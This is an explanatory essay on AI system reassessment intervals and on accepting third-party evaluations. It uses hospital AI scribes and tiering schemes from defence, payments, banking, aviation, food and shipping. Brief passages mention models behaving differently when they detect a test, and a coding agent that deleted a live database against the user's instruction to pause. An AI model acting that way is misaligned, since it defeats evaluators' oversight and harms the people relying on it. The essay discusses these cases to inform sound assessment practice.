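# How often to reassess AI systems, and when to accept evaluations done by others

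## What evaluations, audits and certificates show, and why they go out of date

The developer, a customer or an outside body usually assesses an AI system before people rely on it. Each assessment describes one version of the system, in one setting, at one time. Developers keep changing their systems and users keep finding new uses for them, so a report that was accurate in March can be misleading by September. Anyone using a report has to judge how long it will remain accurate and, if someone else did the assessment, whether it can replace their own.

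Suppose a hospital in England wants an AI scribe, a tool that transcribes consultations and drafts the clinical notes. The supplier offers a certificate and a test report, both several months old. The hospital must decide whether to rely on them and when to check again.

Real hospitals face a similar situation. On 16 January 2026 NHS England, which leads the English health service, opened a registry of 19 suppliers of AI notetaking tools. Its announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), cites a study at nine London sites that covered more than 17,000 patient encounters. Clinicians who used the tool spent 23.5% more of their appointment time interacting directly with patients, appointments ran 8.2% shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. These figures are about time, so a doctor cannot use them to judge whether the tool will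 leave an allergy out of the note. The study also tested a single tool, as it stood in 2025 or earlier, so a hospital that buys from another supplier on the list cannot assume the same gains.

### Evaluation, audit and certificate

An evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In April, HealthDay (2026) reported on an evaluation of AI scribes by Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues. The researchers gave five standard primary care cases to 11 AI tools and 18 human note takers, and 30 raters scored the notes. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes. This evaluation measured the quality of the notes but did not establish whether they are good enough for a particular clinic.

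An audit is a check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, using records, interviews and tests. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, specifies that the criteria must exist before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what to collect. Audits can check things that tests of a model cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. In one of its sample conclusions, the auditors have reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An evaluation could reproduce the tests, but someone has to read the decision records to confirm that the company followed the procedure.

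A certificate is a dated statement by an assessor that a named system or organisation met a named standard. It usually gives the verdict without the measurements behind it, so readers have to check exactly what was assessed. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first in the United States to earn a certificate for responsible use of AI from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The reviewers looked at how the network manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the programme does not evaluate individual AI products. A supplier therefore shows very little about the quality of its AI scribe by saying that a certified hospital uses it.

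It also matters who did the assessment. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first-party assessment is done by the system's provider or by a consultant whom the provider hires and controls. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the system, typically the buyer. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. ISO and IEC class regulators who act for consumers as second parties, whereas Brundage and colleagues count government testing institutes as third parties, which is the more common usage in AI. Strictly, only a third party can issue a certificate, and a supplier's statement vouching for its own product is called a "declaration". Accreditation is a third party's statement that an assessor is competent and impartial.

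In that vocabulary, the English registry, which NHS England calls "self-certified", is a list of declarations. NHS England tells hospitals in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that it endorses none of the suppliers and makes only "preliminary completion checks" on what they submit. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* page adds that "All assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". Yet on the day of the launch Layla McCay, a director of policy at the NHS Confederation, a membership body for health service organisations, welcomed tools that leaders "can be sure comply with clinical safety and data standards" (*Healthcare leaders welcome new national registry for AI note taking tools*, 2026). She read a declaration as a guarantee, and a busy purchasing team could probably do the same.

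### The model and the configured system

Many published test results cover only the model, meaning the trained network alone. A hospital buys and runs a larger system, which *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calls a configured system: the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. *R-BED*, which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the example of a language model that scores well on a benchmark and then receives a tool that moves money, text from untrusted sources, and a human approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The benchmark score is still correct, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to deploy the system.

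A piece of probability arithmetic that Srivastava uses makes the gap easier to see. For one kind of failure in a configured system *A*, the expected loss per use is

$$E[L_F \mid A] = P(F \mid A)\; P(H \mid F, A)\; E[S \mid H, F, A]$$

where *F* is the failure, *H* is harm that follows from it after the safeguards have acted, and *S* is the severity of that harm. Testing the model bears mostly on the first factor. The second depends on the safeguards and the people around the model, and the third on where the system is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scribe makes a dangerous error in one note in 100 and that clinicians who read the drafts catch nine such errors in ten. One note in 1,000 then enters the record with a dangerous error in it. If the clinicians grow careless and catch only seven in ten, the figure rises to three in 1,000, although nobody has touched the model and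 its test score is what it always was.

The formula leaves out harm that arises without any failure, such as harm from deliberate misuse. Srivastava says nobody has yet shown that his wider method improves decisions, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether it does.

Testing the whole configured system is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a model to a system to several interacting systems adds sources of variation to the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, said in the same NPR report that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific setting of the test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating an assessment of one part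 as if it covered the whole.

### Four ways a correct result stops being true

The most obvious reason an evaluation goes out of date is that the system changes. In February 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator of medical devices, held a workshop that examined, among other products, a tool that uses a large language model to summarise patient notes. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, a developer can change such a tool's underlying model, the rules or workflow that control it, the background information it receives and its settings. A change to one of these can indirectly affect the others. The participants thought small rewordings of the prompt were fairly safe and switching to another version of the underlying model was much less safe. They also worried that a series of minor updates could add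 up to a different product.

A new function can even change whether a tool is legally a medical device. In October 2025, NHS England wanted every supplier to hold class 1 medical device accreditation (*Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, 2025). By July 2026, the MHRA had decided that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under current law, while tools that support diagnosis or treatment are. NHS England passed this on to hospitals in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) and told them to review any added function that might alter a product's status. A supplier's paperwork can therefore go out of date because the product has changed or because the rules have.

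An evaluation can go out of date even if the system stays the same, because its use or its users can change. The note summariser discussed at the MHRA workshop relies on clinicians to read and correct each summary. Participants doubted that this protection would last, because people check less thoroughly as they come to trust a tool. They suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback, though they noted that other things also affect review times. They also agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably call for reassessment. NHS England warns that scribes may perform unevenly across accents, regional dialects and speech impairments, so a study from London may not show how well a scribe would work in a Newcastle hospital.

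People also get better at elicitation, which means drawing out what a system can do. Users and researchers try new prompts, attach new tools or give the model more attempts, and find abilities that the first testers missed. Testers who find a capability have shown that it exists, but a system may still have capabilities they didn't find with the methods and time they had.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model before release. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before release but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Users have months to work with a model after its release. A reassuring result from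 a short test is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do, which later work may raise even if the model doesn't change.

Finally, tests lose value over time. Their questions and answers can leak into the data used to train new models, and the best systems can score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop using it because of growing contamination from such leaks. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI also examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or roughly one task in six across the whole benchmark,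 had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A score of 80% in a report from late 2025 was an accurate count of tasks passed, but it is now hard to know how much of that score came from skill rather than memory, and how many of the failures were due to faulty tests.

Keeping tests secret would not solve every problem. Participants at the MHRA workshop discussed a research tool for inherited eye disease whose makers expect it to cover more genes over time. They noted that a fixed set of test cases would represent the tool's work less and less well. If the set were replaced, new scores would not be comparable with old ones. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that evaluators are already losing the ability to test models without the models detecting it.

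A supplier can promise to freeze the version that the hospital tested, which is useful but addresses only the first of these four causes. The hospital can anticipate a new model version or a new group of patients and treat either as a trigger, meaning an event that requires reassessment before the scheduled date. But it gets no notice when clinicians stop reading carefully or a stranger finds a prompt that gets around a safeguard, so it also needs scheduled reassessments for slow or hidden changes like these.

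### When to reassess, and whose evidence to accept

The hospital therefore has two decisions to make. The first is the reassessment interval, which is the longest time it will allow between scheduled assessments, and the triggers for reassessing sooner. The second is acceptance, which means whether to rely on somebody else's evidence instead of repeating the work. Each decision limits what the other can achieve, which is a reason not to leave the first to the safety team and the second to purchasing.

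Cost is one reason to accept evaluations done by others. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that even the lightest of their four levels of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for an AI developer, and the next level $1 million or more. No hospital will pay that every few months to learn about the model underneath its scribe. If 50 buyers split the cost of a $500,000 audit, each pays $10,000, or $40,000 a year for four audits. But a mistake in a shared report affects everyone who accepted it, and the report can't cover local facts. NHS England expects each hospital to write its own safety case, a structured argument that the tool is safe in that setting, and to collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Hospitals can use the money they save by sharing audits to do these local checks more often.

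Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want each conclusion to state its validity conditions, which are the facts, such as the model version and safeguards, that must stay true for the result to hold. The conclusion would lapse when any of these conditions fails. Without them, the recipient of an old report must find out what has changed since the tests, and past some point that takes as much work as running new ones. Others therefore have good reason to refuse evidence from an assessor who rarely reassesses.

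A hospital that decides separately how old a test report it will accept and when to reassess the system can end up relying on older evidence than it realizes. Suppose it accepts a nine-month-old report when it buys the system and schedules its own next check for a year later. Each choice seems tolerable by itself, but just before that check, the hospital will be treating patients based on evidence that is 21 months old.

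## How other industries sort suppliers and set the time between checks

Buyers of aircraft parts, food and shipping have dealt with evidence that goes out of date for much longer than hospitals buying AI scribes. They can't check every supplier every month, so they have written rules for deciding which ones to check more thoroughly or more often. Under some rules, the buyer estimates how much harm a supplier could cause by failing and uses that to put it in a tier, a group of suppliers that are all assessed equally thoroughly and equally often. This happens before anyone has looked at the supplier's work. Other rules depend on how the supplier did in earlier checks, and one with a good record can go longer between checks.

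### Tiers set by the harm a failure could cause

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to sort its contractors by the sensitivity of the information they hold. The full rule is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Level 1 has 15 requirements and is for companies that hold only federal contract information, which is ordinary non-public material about a contract. Level 2 has 110 requirements and is for companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but which law or policy requires the government to protect. Level 3 adds 24 more for the most critical programmes. The official who runs a purchase picks the level using a list of factors that includes the importance of the mission, the threat of losing the information and the damage a security gap could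 do, but not the company's past performance.

At Level 2, the assessor marks each requirement as met or not met and deducts one, three or five points for most failures, depending on the damage the gap could cause. A company that scores at least 88 out of 110 can get a conditional status with some gaps still open. These must all be one-point gaps, with one exception for encryption, and a few requirements can't stay open at all. The conditional status expires if the company doesn't close the gaps within 180 days. A final status lasts three years, but the assessment lapses if a senior company official doesn't affirm each year between assessments that the company still complies, according to the Department of War. The affirmation requires no new test, but it makes a named person answerable for changes since the last one. Government assessors can also investigate a company whose status is in doubt,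 and their finding overrides the one on record.

Companies at Level 1, the lowest level, assess themselves every year, while those at Levels 2 and 3 are assessed every three years. Assessments at the higher levels are more thorough. The original design also made them more independent by requiring an outside assessor for many Level 2 contracts and a government team for Level 3.

Under the rule, the three years also run from the date of the conditional status, even if the company closes its last gap months later. The department agreed to accept some older government assessments in place of new ones if the company had a perfect score, and it again counted the three years from the original assessment. Counting this way keeps a buyer from unknowingly adding one period of validity to another, and would have helped the hospital with its nine-month-old report.

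Most of the outside checking is now on hold. On 13 July, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) suspended the phase of CMMC due to start on 10 November, on the grounds that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* forbid officials to make new demands for outside Level 2 or Level 3 assessments and order them to remove existing ones from contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reported that a memo of 3 September made the pause binding on contracting officers. Self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments continue, so in the ISO/IEC vocabulary the department has largely gone back from certificates to declarations.

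Besides the complaints about cost, MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed a severe shortage of assessors. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that by September she wanted a more dynamic programme that relied less on assessments at a single point in time. The department's task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

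Sorting suppliers by potential harm works only if the harm is estimated well, and here the estimate depends on how other people label the information a supplier receives. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, with the pause still in force, witnesses said that officials and large contractors mark information inconsistently, so small firms end up securing whole packages of data when only a little of it needs protection. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie's five-person company received a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any fixes. Lattie said the task force had found that clearer marking could do more than anything else to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

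Card companies sort merchants mainly by how many card transactions they handle in a year, a cruder measure that is harder to get wrong. The count roughly indicates how many cards a thief could steal. Every merchant that takes card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), but larger merchants must supply more proof. Under the levels that Visa and Mastercard have long used, a merchant with more than six million transactions a year needs a full annual report from a qualified assessor, who may be a trained member of its own staff. Most smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire. Merchants with systems exposed to the internet generally also need an outside vulnerability scan every three months. The scan is automated and cheap, so card companies can require it more often than the full assessment. They take a merchant's record into account only after a breach,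 when they can move a small merchant to the top level.

Banks apply the same reasoning to their own models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default. For 15 years, US banks worked under SR 11-7, supervisory guidance from 2011 that called for reviewing each model at least once a year. The law firm Orrick writes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation and had come to be applied more prescriptively than its drafters intended, especially at community banks.

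In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) tells banks to judge a model's materiality from its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. Complexity and poor data count separately, as inherent risk. For example, a simple formula that values $20 billion of mortgages would be highly material, while an elaborate neural network that decides which customers get a leaflet probably wouldn't be. The bank may only need to list the leaflet model, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it matter more. The mortgage formula needs rigorous validation, generally before its first use, although a bank with an urgent need can use the model before validation if it restricts the model or monitors it more closely.

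The new guidance sets no fixed interval for validating models. The frequency depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

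The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) out of the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models, which change less often, remain covered. A bank therefore has to set its own schedule, under its general risk controls, for a chatbot or AI agent that may change every few months. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

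### Intervals set by the supplier's record

Schemes that sort suppliers by potential harm can assign a new supplier to a tier on its first day. A track record takes time to build, so schemes that rely on one usually start new suppliers with a short interval between checks or an ordinary level of checking.

Aircraft and engine makers share audits of suppliers' special processes, such as welding and heat treatment, through Nadcap, a programme run by the nonprofit Performance Review Institute. A first accreditation lasts 12 months. Suppliers with a sustained clean record can earn 18 months and later 24. Specialist committees limit how many findings a supplier can have and how serious they can be, and late replies to auditors count against the supplier. A supplier that stops meeting the conditions returns to a shorter interval.

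In food manufacturing, the time until the next audit depends mostly on the result of the latest one. BRCGS, which grew out of the British Retail Consortium, publishes a food safety standard under which auditors class each fault as minor, major or critical. Under Issue 9, the edition that took effect in 2023, the number of faults in each class determines a grade from AA to D. Factories with the top three grades are audited again after 12 months, and those with the bottom two after six. A factory with one major fault and ten minor ones gets a B. An eleventh minor fault would lower the grade to a C and halve the interval, which gives the factory a strong reason to dispute that fault.

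The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports, combines both kinds of rule. Under the system its members introduced in 2011, a ship gets two points for being a tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship and one for being more than 12 years old. It can also get up to two for its flag state's record, two for a poorly performing company, one for a poorly performing classification society (the body that surveys its hull and machinery) and one for repeated detentions in port. Five points make it high risk. A 15-year-old oil tanker run by a company with a poor record is therefore high risk even if no inspector has ever detained it.

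Low-risk status has stricter conditions. The flag, the classification society and the company all need strong records. The ship itself must have had at least one inspection in the past 36 months, with no more than five deficiencies in any inspection and no detentions. A ship that hasn't been inspected in that time can't qualify, even if it has no recorded problems.

Each risk class has an inspection window. The port authority may inspect a ship once its window opens, and must inspect it at its next port call after the window closes. The authority must also inspect a ship after a collision, a grounding or suspected pollution, regardless of the window.

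| Scheme | Tier or status | Entry condition | Time between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Level 1 | Holds federal contract information only | Self-assessment and affirmation every year |
| | Level 2, self-assessed | Holds controlled unclassified information | Self-assessment every 3 years, affirmation every year |
| | Level 2, outside assessor (suspended) | Holds controlled unclassified information and the contract requires a certificate | Certification every 3 years, affirmation every year |
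| | Level 3, government assessor (suspended) | Works on the most critical programmes and already has an outside Level 2 certification | Certification at both levels every 3 years, affirmation every year |
| PCI DSS | Level 1 | More than 6 million transactions a year, or a breach | Full assessment every year, scan every 3 months |
| | Level 2 | 1 to 6 million transactions | Questionnaire every year, scan every 3 months |
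| | Level 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online transactions | Questionnaire every year, scan every 3 months |
| | Level 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online transactions, or up to 1 million in all | The merchant's bank decides, usually a questionnaire every year |
| Bank models (2026 guidance) | Material | High exposure or important purpose | No fixed interval |
| | Immaterial | Low exposure and minor purpose | No fixed interval; listing and monitoring may be enough |
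| Nadcap | Standard | Passes the audit and resolves its findings | 12 months |
| | Merit | Sustained clean record within the committee's limits | 18 months, then 24 |
| BRCGS (Issue 9) | AA, A or B | Up to 16 minor faults, or 1 major and up to 10 minor | 12 months |
| | C or D | 17 to 30 minor faults, or 1 major and 11 to 24 minor, or 2 major and up to 16 minor | 6 months |
| | No certificate | Any critical fault, a major fault against a fundamental requirement, or more faults than a D allows | New audit needed |
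| Paris MoU | Low risk | Strong flag, society and company; inspected in the past 36 months, with no detention and never more than 5 deficiencies | Window opens at 24 months, closes at 36 |
| | Standard risk | Neither low nor high | Window opens at 10 months, closes at 12 |
| | High risk | 5 or more points | Window opens at 5 months, closes at 6 |

### A ship that earns a longer interval and loses it

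A hypothetical six-year-old container ship has a good flag, classification society and company. In month 0 an inspector finds eight deficiencies, too many for low-risk status, so the ship is classed as standard risk. Inspectors return in months 11, 22 and 33 and find three deficiencies, then two, then one.

After month 36 the bad inspection is too old to count, and the ship becomes low risk. Its next inspection window is counted from the last inspection, in month 33, so it opens in month 57 and closes in month 69. An inspector boards in month 62 and finds seven deficiencies, none serious enough to detain the ship. The ship immediately returns to standard risk. The next window opens in month 72 and closes in month 74, and the ship can't become low risk again until after month 98.

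The ship took three years to qualify for the long interval and lost it after one inspection. Losing it that quickly protects the ports, but only from the day of the inspection. Nobody had inspected the ship for 29 months, so some of the seven deficiencies could have been there for most of that time. On the standard schedule, an inspector would have had to board at the first call after month 45. A long interval saves the most effort on ships that stay in good condition, but it also delays the discovery of problems on ships that don't.

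The ship can also lose its status, and be inspected more often, because of problems on sister ships. The Paris MoU rates a company on deficiencies and detentions across its whole fleet. This lets inspectors respond to signs of bad management before the problems reach every vessel, though it seems harsh when the ship itself is well kept.

### The switching rules in ISO 2859-1

Factories that receive goods in batches use a more formal version of the same idea. The international standard ISO 2859-1 sets how many items an inspector takes from each batch, or lot, and how many of them can be defective before the lot is rejected. The buyer first chooses an acceptance quality limit, roughly the worst average defect rate it will accept. For a lot of 2,000 parts and a limit of 1%, an inspector doing normal inspection at the standard's usual level tests 125 parts and accepts the lot if no more than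 three are defective. Tightened inspection allows only two defective parts in a sample of the same size, and reduced inspection requires testing only 50 parts.

The 1999 edition sets these rules for moving between them:

- Inspection starts at normal. It becomes tightened when the inspector rejects two lots out of five or fewer in a row.
- Five accepted lots in a row bring it back to normal.
- If rejections under tightened inspection add up to five first, the buyer stops accepting lots under the scheme until the supplier has fixed the problem. Inspection then restarts at tightened.
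- Normal becomes reduced when the supplier's "switching score" reaches 30, production is steady and the authority in charge agrees.
- A single rejected lot, or irregular production, ends reduced inspection.

The switching score rises by three for each lot that would have passed under the next stricter quality limit. If the sampling plan allows at most one defective item, the score instead rises by two for each accepted lot. Any lot that doesn't add to the score resets it to zero, so a supplier needs 10 or 15 good lots in a row, depending on the plan.

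The probability arithmetic explains why so few lots are enough. If a share *p* of the parts is defective, the chance that a lot passes is

$$P(p)=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where *n* is the sample size and *c* the number of defective parts allowed. With 125 parts and three allowed, a supplier whose true defect rate is 1% gets 96% of its lots through, and one with a rate of 3% gets 48% through. One bad result proves little. But the chance of at least two rejections in the first five lots is about 1% for the better supplier and 83% for the worse one. Once on tightened inspection, the worse supplier passes only 27% of the time and reaches its fifth rejection after about seven lots on average.

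Earning reduced inspection is harder than staying on normal inspection. In this example the next stricter limit allows two defective parts, so the supplier needs ten lots in a row with no more than two in each sample. A supplier with a true defect rate of 1% has a 25% chance of doing this in any given ten lots, while one with a rate of 0.5% has a 77% chance. Reduced inspection therefore goes mostly to suppliers who are comfortably better than the buyer requires, so they can get somewhat worse before the smaller samples become dangerous.

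### What the schemes assume

These methods work best when the product stays the same. A furnace that passes an audit in March will normally be the same furnace in September, and a ship keeps its hull and engines for decades. ISO 2859-1 ends reduced inspection when production becomes irregular, even if the last lot was perfect. An AI developer that replaces the model under its product three times a year builds up a record of tests on systems its customers no longer use, which makes it harder to justify longer intervals as a reward for good results. Some of the record may still apply, because a company changes more slowly than its models do. Brundage and colleagues would audit governance and safety culture periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour continuously. Srivastava would link each piece of evidence to the configuration it came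 from, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part.

The schemes also rely on large numbers of comparable units. Paris MoU inspectors carry out more than 15,000 inspections a year, enough to establish what is typical for a ship. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each releases a few a year. If a developer passes three annual audits in a row, and each audit is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, that chance could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, since $(1-0.63)^3$ is about 0.05. Three hundred passes in a row would lower that limit to about 1%.

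The hospital is better placed to use lot sampling than someone auditing the model's developer. A scribe in a busy hospital might produce 2,000 notes a week, and as long as the configured system doesn't change, those notes can be treated as a lot just as a batch of machine parts can. The hospital could check 125 of them and apply switching rules much like those in ISO 2859-1. It would have to decide what counts as a defect, and sample departments or accents separately where it expected the scribe to do worse.

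Sorting AI suppliers would also require finding their defects, and older industries have ways to do this. Port inspectors enter deficiencies in a shared database, and banks can often trace a wave of card fraud to the merchant that leaked the card numbers. Inspecting a finished part may not reveal faults such as bad heat treatment, so Nadcap auditors examine the process instead. An AI scribe's worst errors can also be invisible in the finished note, because a note that omits an allergy looks the same as one for a patient who has none. Unless someone compares the note with the recording, the hospital will count that consultation as a success.

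## Sorting AI systems into tiers by capability and by use

Most AI systems lack the kind of long record that can earn a ship its tier, so sorting them depends mostly on the harm they could cause. Nobody can measure that directly, so people use proxies: the computing power used to train the model, the size of its developer, its measured capability, or the setting where it is used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, suggests comparing such measures by how early they can be known, how hard they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check them.

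Two systems make good test cases because one could rank low by capability but high by use, and the other the reverse. The first is a payment agent, a small firm's modestly capable model that has permission to send money from a company's bank account. The second is an in-house frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, which only its developer's staff use, for example to write code and run experiments.

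### What each basis catches and misses

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the methods for counting it are fairly well settled, and the operator of a data centre may be able to confirm the figure. This helps explain why lawmakers have used it for thresholds. But it doesn't measure the computing the model uses once people run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the illustration of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations if the model answers in one pass, but may need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model can reason for longer or try many answers.

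A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by adapting an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The California experts concluded that compute works best as an easy first filter, if regulators use it at all. Such a filter would catch the in-house model but miss the payment agent.

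Developer size is even easier to observe, since company accounts report headcount and revenue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models, partly because model thresholds written before reasoning models appeared failed to cover them. But size is a poor guide to which companies matter. A size threshold could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built highly influential models, yet cover large, old firms that are only trying AI out. A company could also avoid the threshold by using contractors or moving the work to a small subsidiary. The threshold would again miss the payment agent's supplier, and it would cover the in-house model only if its developer is large.

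Measured capability is much closer to what regulators worry about, at least for misuse. Outsiders can rerun the tests if they have access, but nobody can run them until the model exists. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold, and includes models that lead only in a specialised field. Brundage and colleagues base their definition on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that it would miss a system that is dangerous in one area and mediocre elsewhere, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

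A developer who wants a low tier can test briefly, with weak prompts and no tools. The payment agent would get a low tier even from an honest test, because it isn't very capable. The in-house model would get a high tier if anybody outside the company could test it, but Brundage and colleagues report that assessors usually can't see systems a company uses only internally.

The setting of use covers whom a system affects, what it may do on its own and whether anyone can undo any harm it causes. A buyer can learn much of this from the system's configuration, such as its list of tools and spending limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents by autonomy and records how sensitive their data is, whether their actions are reversible and how many people they affect. It treats a vendor's certificate or claimed capability level as insufficient by itself.

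This is the only one of the four bases that catches the payment agent. The World Internet Conference report describes a similar real case from July 2025, when a coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. The agent needed no unusual ability, only access to the database.

The setting reveals little about what a system could do if someone stole it, misused it or widened its permissions. A company can also easily misdescribe the setting, for example by listing a human approval step that staff click through without reading, or by declaring a narrower purpose than the real one. The California experts, citing earlier AI policy in New York, warn that a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

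Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even if a model is never released. A form that counts only customers would put the in-house model in the lowest tier, because it has none. A better form would ask whether the model can edit the company's code, start training runs or reach the files that hold other models.

Sorting by capability alone therefore misses one of the two test cases and sorting by setting alone misses the other, so a sound scheme needs both. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can do separately from what its owner allows it to do. The first rating informs the second but does not determine it.

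### Combining capability and setting

The simplest way to combine capability and use is to assign a system a tier for each and take the higher one. The payment agent then gets its tier from its use, and the in-house model gets its tier from its capability.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, apply this idea to twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. They score each from 1 to 3, and a single 3 makes the agent high risk. They chose this rule because an average can hide an extreme. If *k* of *n* dimensions score 3 and the rest score 1, the average is

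$$\bar{s} = 1 + \frac{2k}{n}$$

An agent that scores 3 for full authority to move money and 1 on the other eleven dimensions would average 1.17, the same as Liu and colleagues' example of an assistant that looks things up in company documents. With 1s elsewhere, it would need a 3 on three dimensions to reach 1.5, their dividing line between low and medium averages. Their example of a decision-support agent averages 1.42, below that line, but counts as high risk because it scores 3 for handling regulated data.

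One weakness of taking the highest score is that a single wrong score can change the tier. Liu and colleagues' example of a transaction agent seems to contain such an error. The agent executes purchases and payments, yet they give it a 1 for action authority, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. This makes it medium risk. With a 3, the rubric's score for full transaction authority, it would be high risk.

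The rule can also put too many systems in the top tier. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are high risk and none is low. They anticipate the complaint that this is too strict, and mention NHS ambient voice tools as a technology that was worth introducing despite its high-risk features. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This is convincing for irreversible payments but less convincing for data sensitivity, because nearly every hospital tool touches patient records, and a tier that contains nearly every tool doesn't help anyone decide what to check first. A hospital could let only a few dimensions, such as irreversible harm, force a system into the top tier.

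A grid avoids some of this by setting a tier for each combination of capability level and setting. It can also show how the two interact. Among agents that move money, a weak model may need as much checking as a strong one because it makes more mistakes. Among tools that only give advice, a weak model may need much less because it has less knowledge that could be dangerous. The drawback is having to justify every cell, which means 25 decisions for five capability levels and five settings.

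Adding up a score looks more precise, but it can go badly wrong at the extremes. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose this formula for AI agents in banks:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

*I* is the potential impact from 1 to 10, *A* is autonomy from 1 to 5, and *T* is a weighted count of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the top tier, and one below 15.2 puts it in the bottom tier. The cap helps prevent an agent from scoring high just because it has many harmless tools. If the score were simply impact times autonomy plus the weighted tool count, a harmless document indexer with 60 read-only tools would score 32, close to the most dangerous agents, instead of the 9.2 it gets under the formula.

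A payment agent with the maximum impact of 10 can still land in the bottom tier, where Narayanan and Nagaraj require only checks on the distribution of its outputs. An agent whose single tool is for wire transfers adds 5 to *T*, and its autonomy is 2 if transfers go through after a delay unless a person steps in. Its score is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14. The low autonomy score keeps the total low, even though an assessor would first want to find out whether anybody watches during the delay. A score like this is more useful for ranking systems within a tier than for choosing the tier.

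### The tier rules in R-BED

Srivastava uses ordered rules rather than numerical weights in R-BED. The rules apply to each pathway, or route by which a system could cause harm, so one system can have pathways in several tiers. The assessor makes five judgments: how serious the consequence is (class 1 to 4), how widely it could spread (exposure 1 to 4), how well the controls have been shown to work, whether the evidence is current, and whether staff would detect a problem before it does harm.

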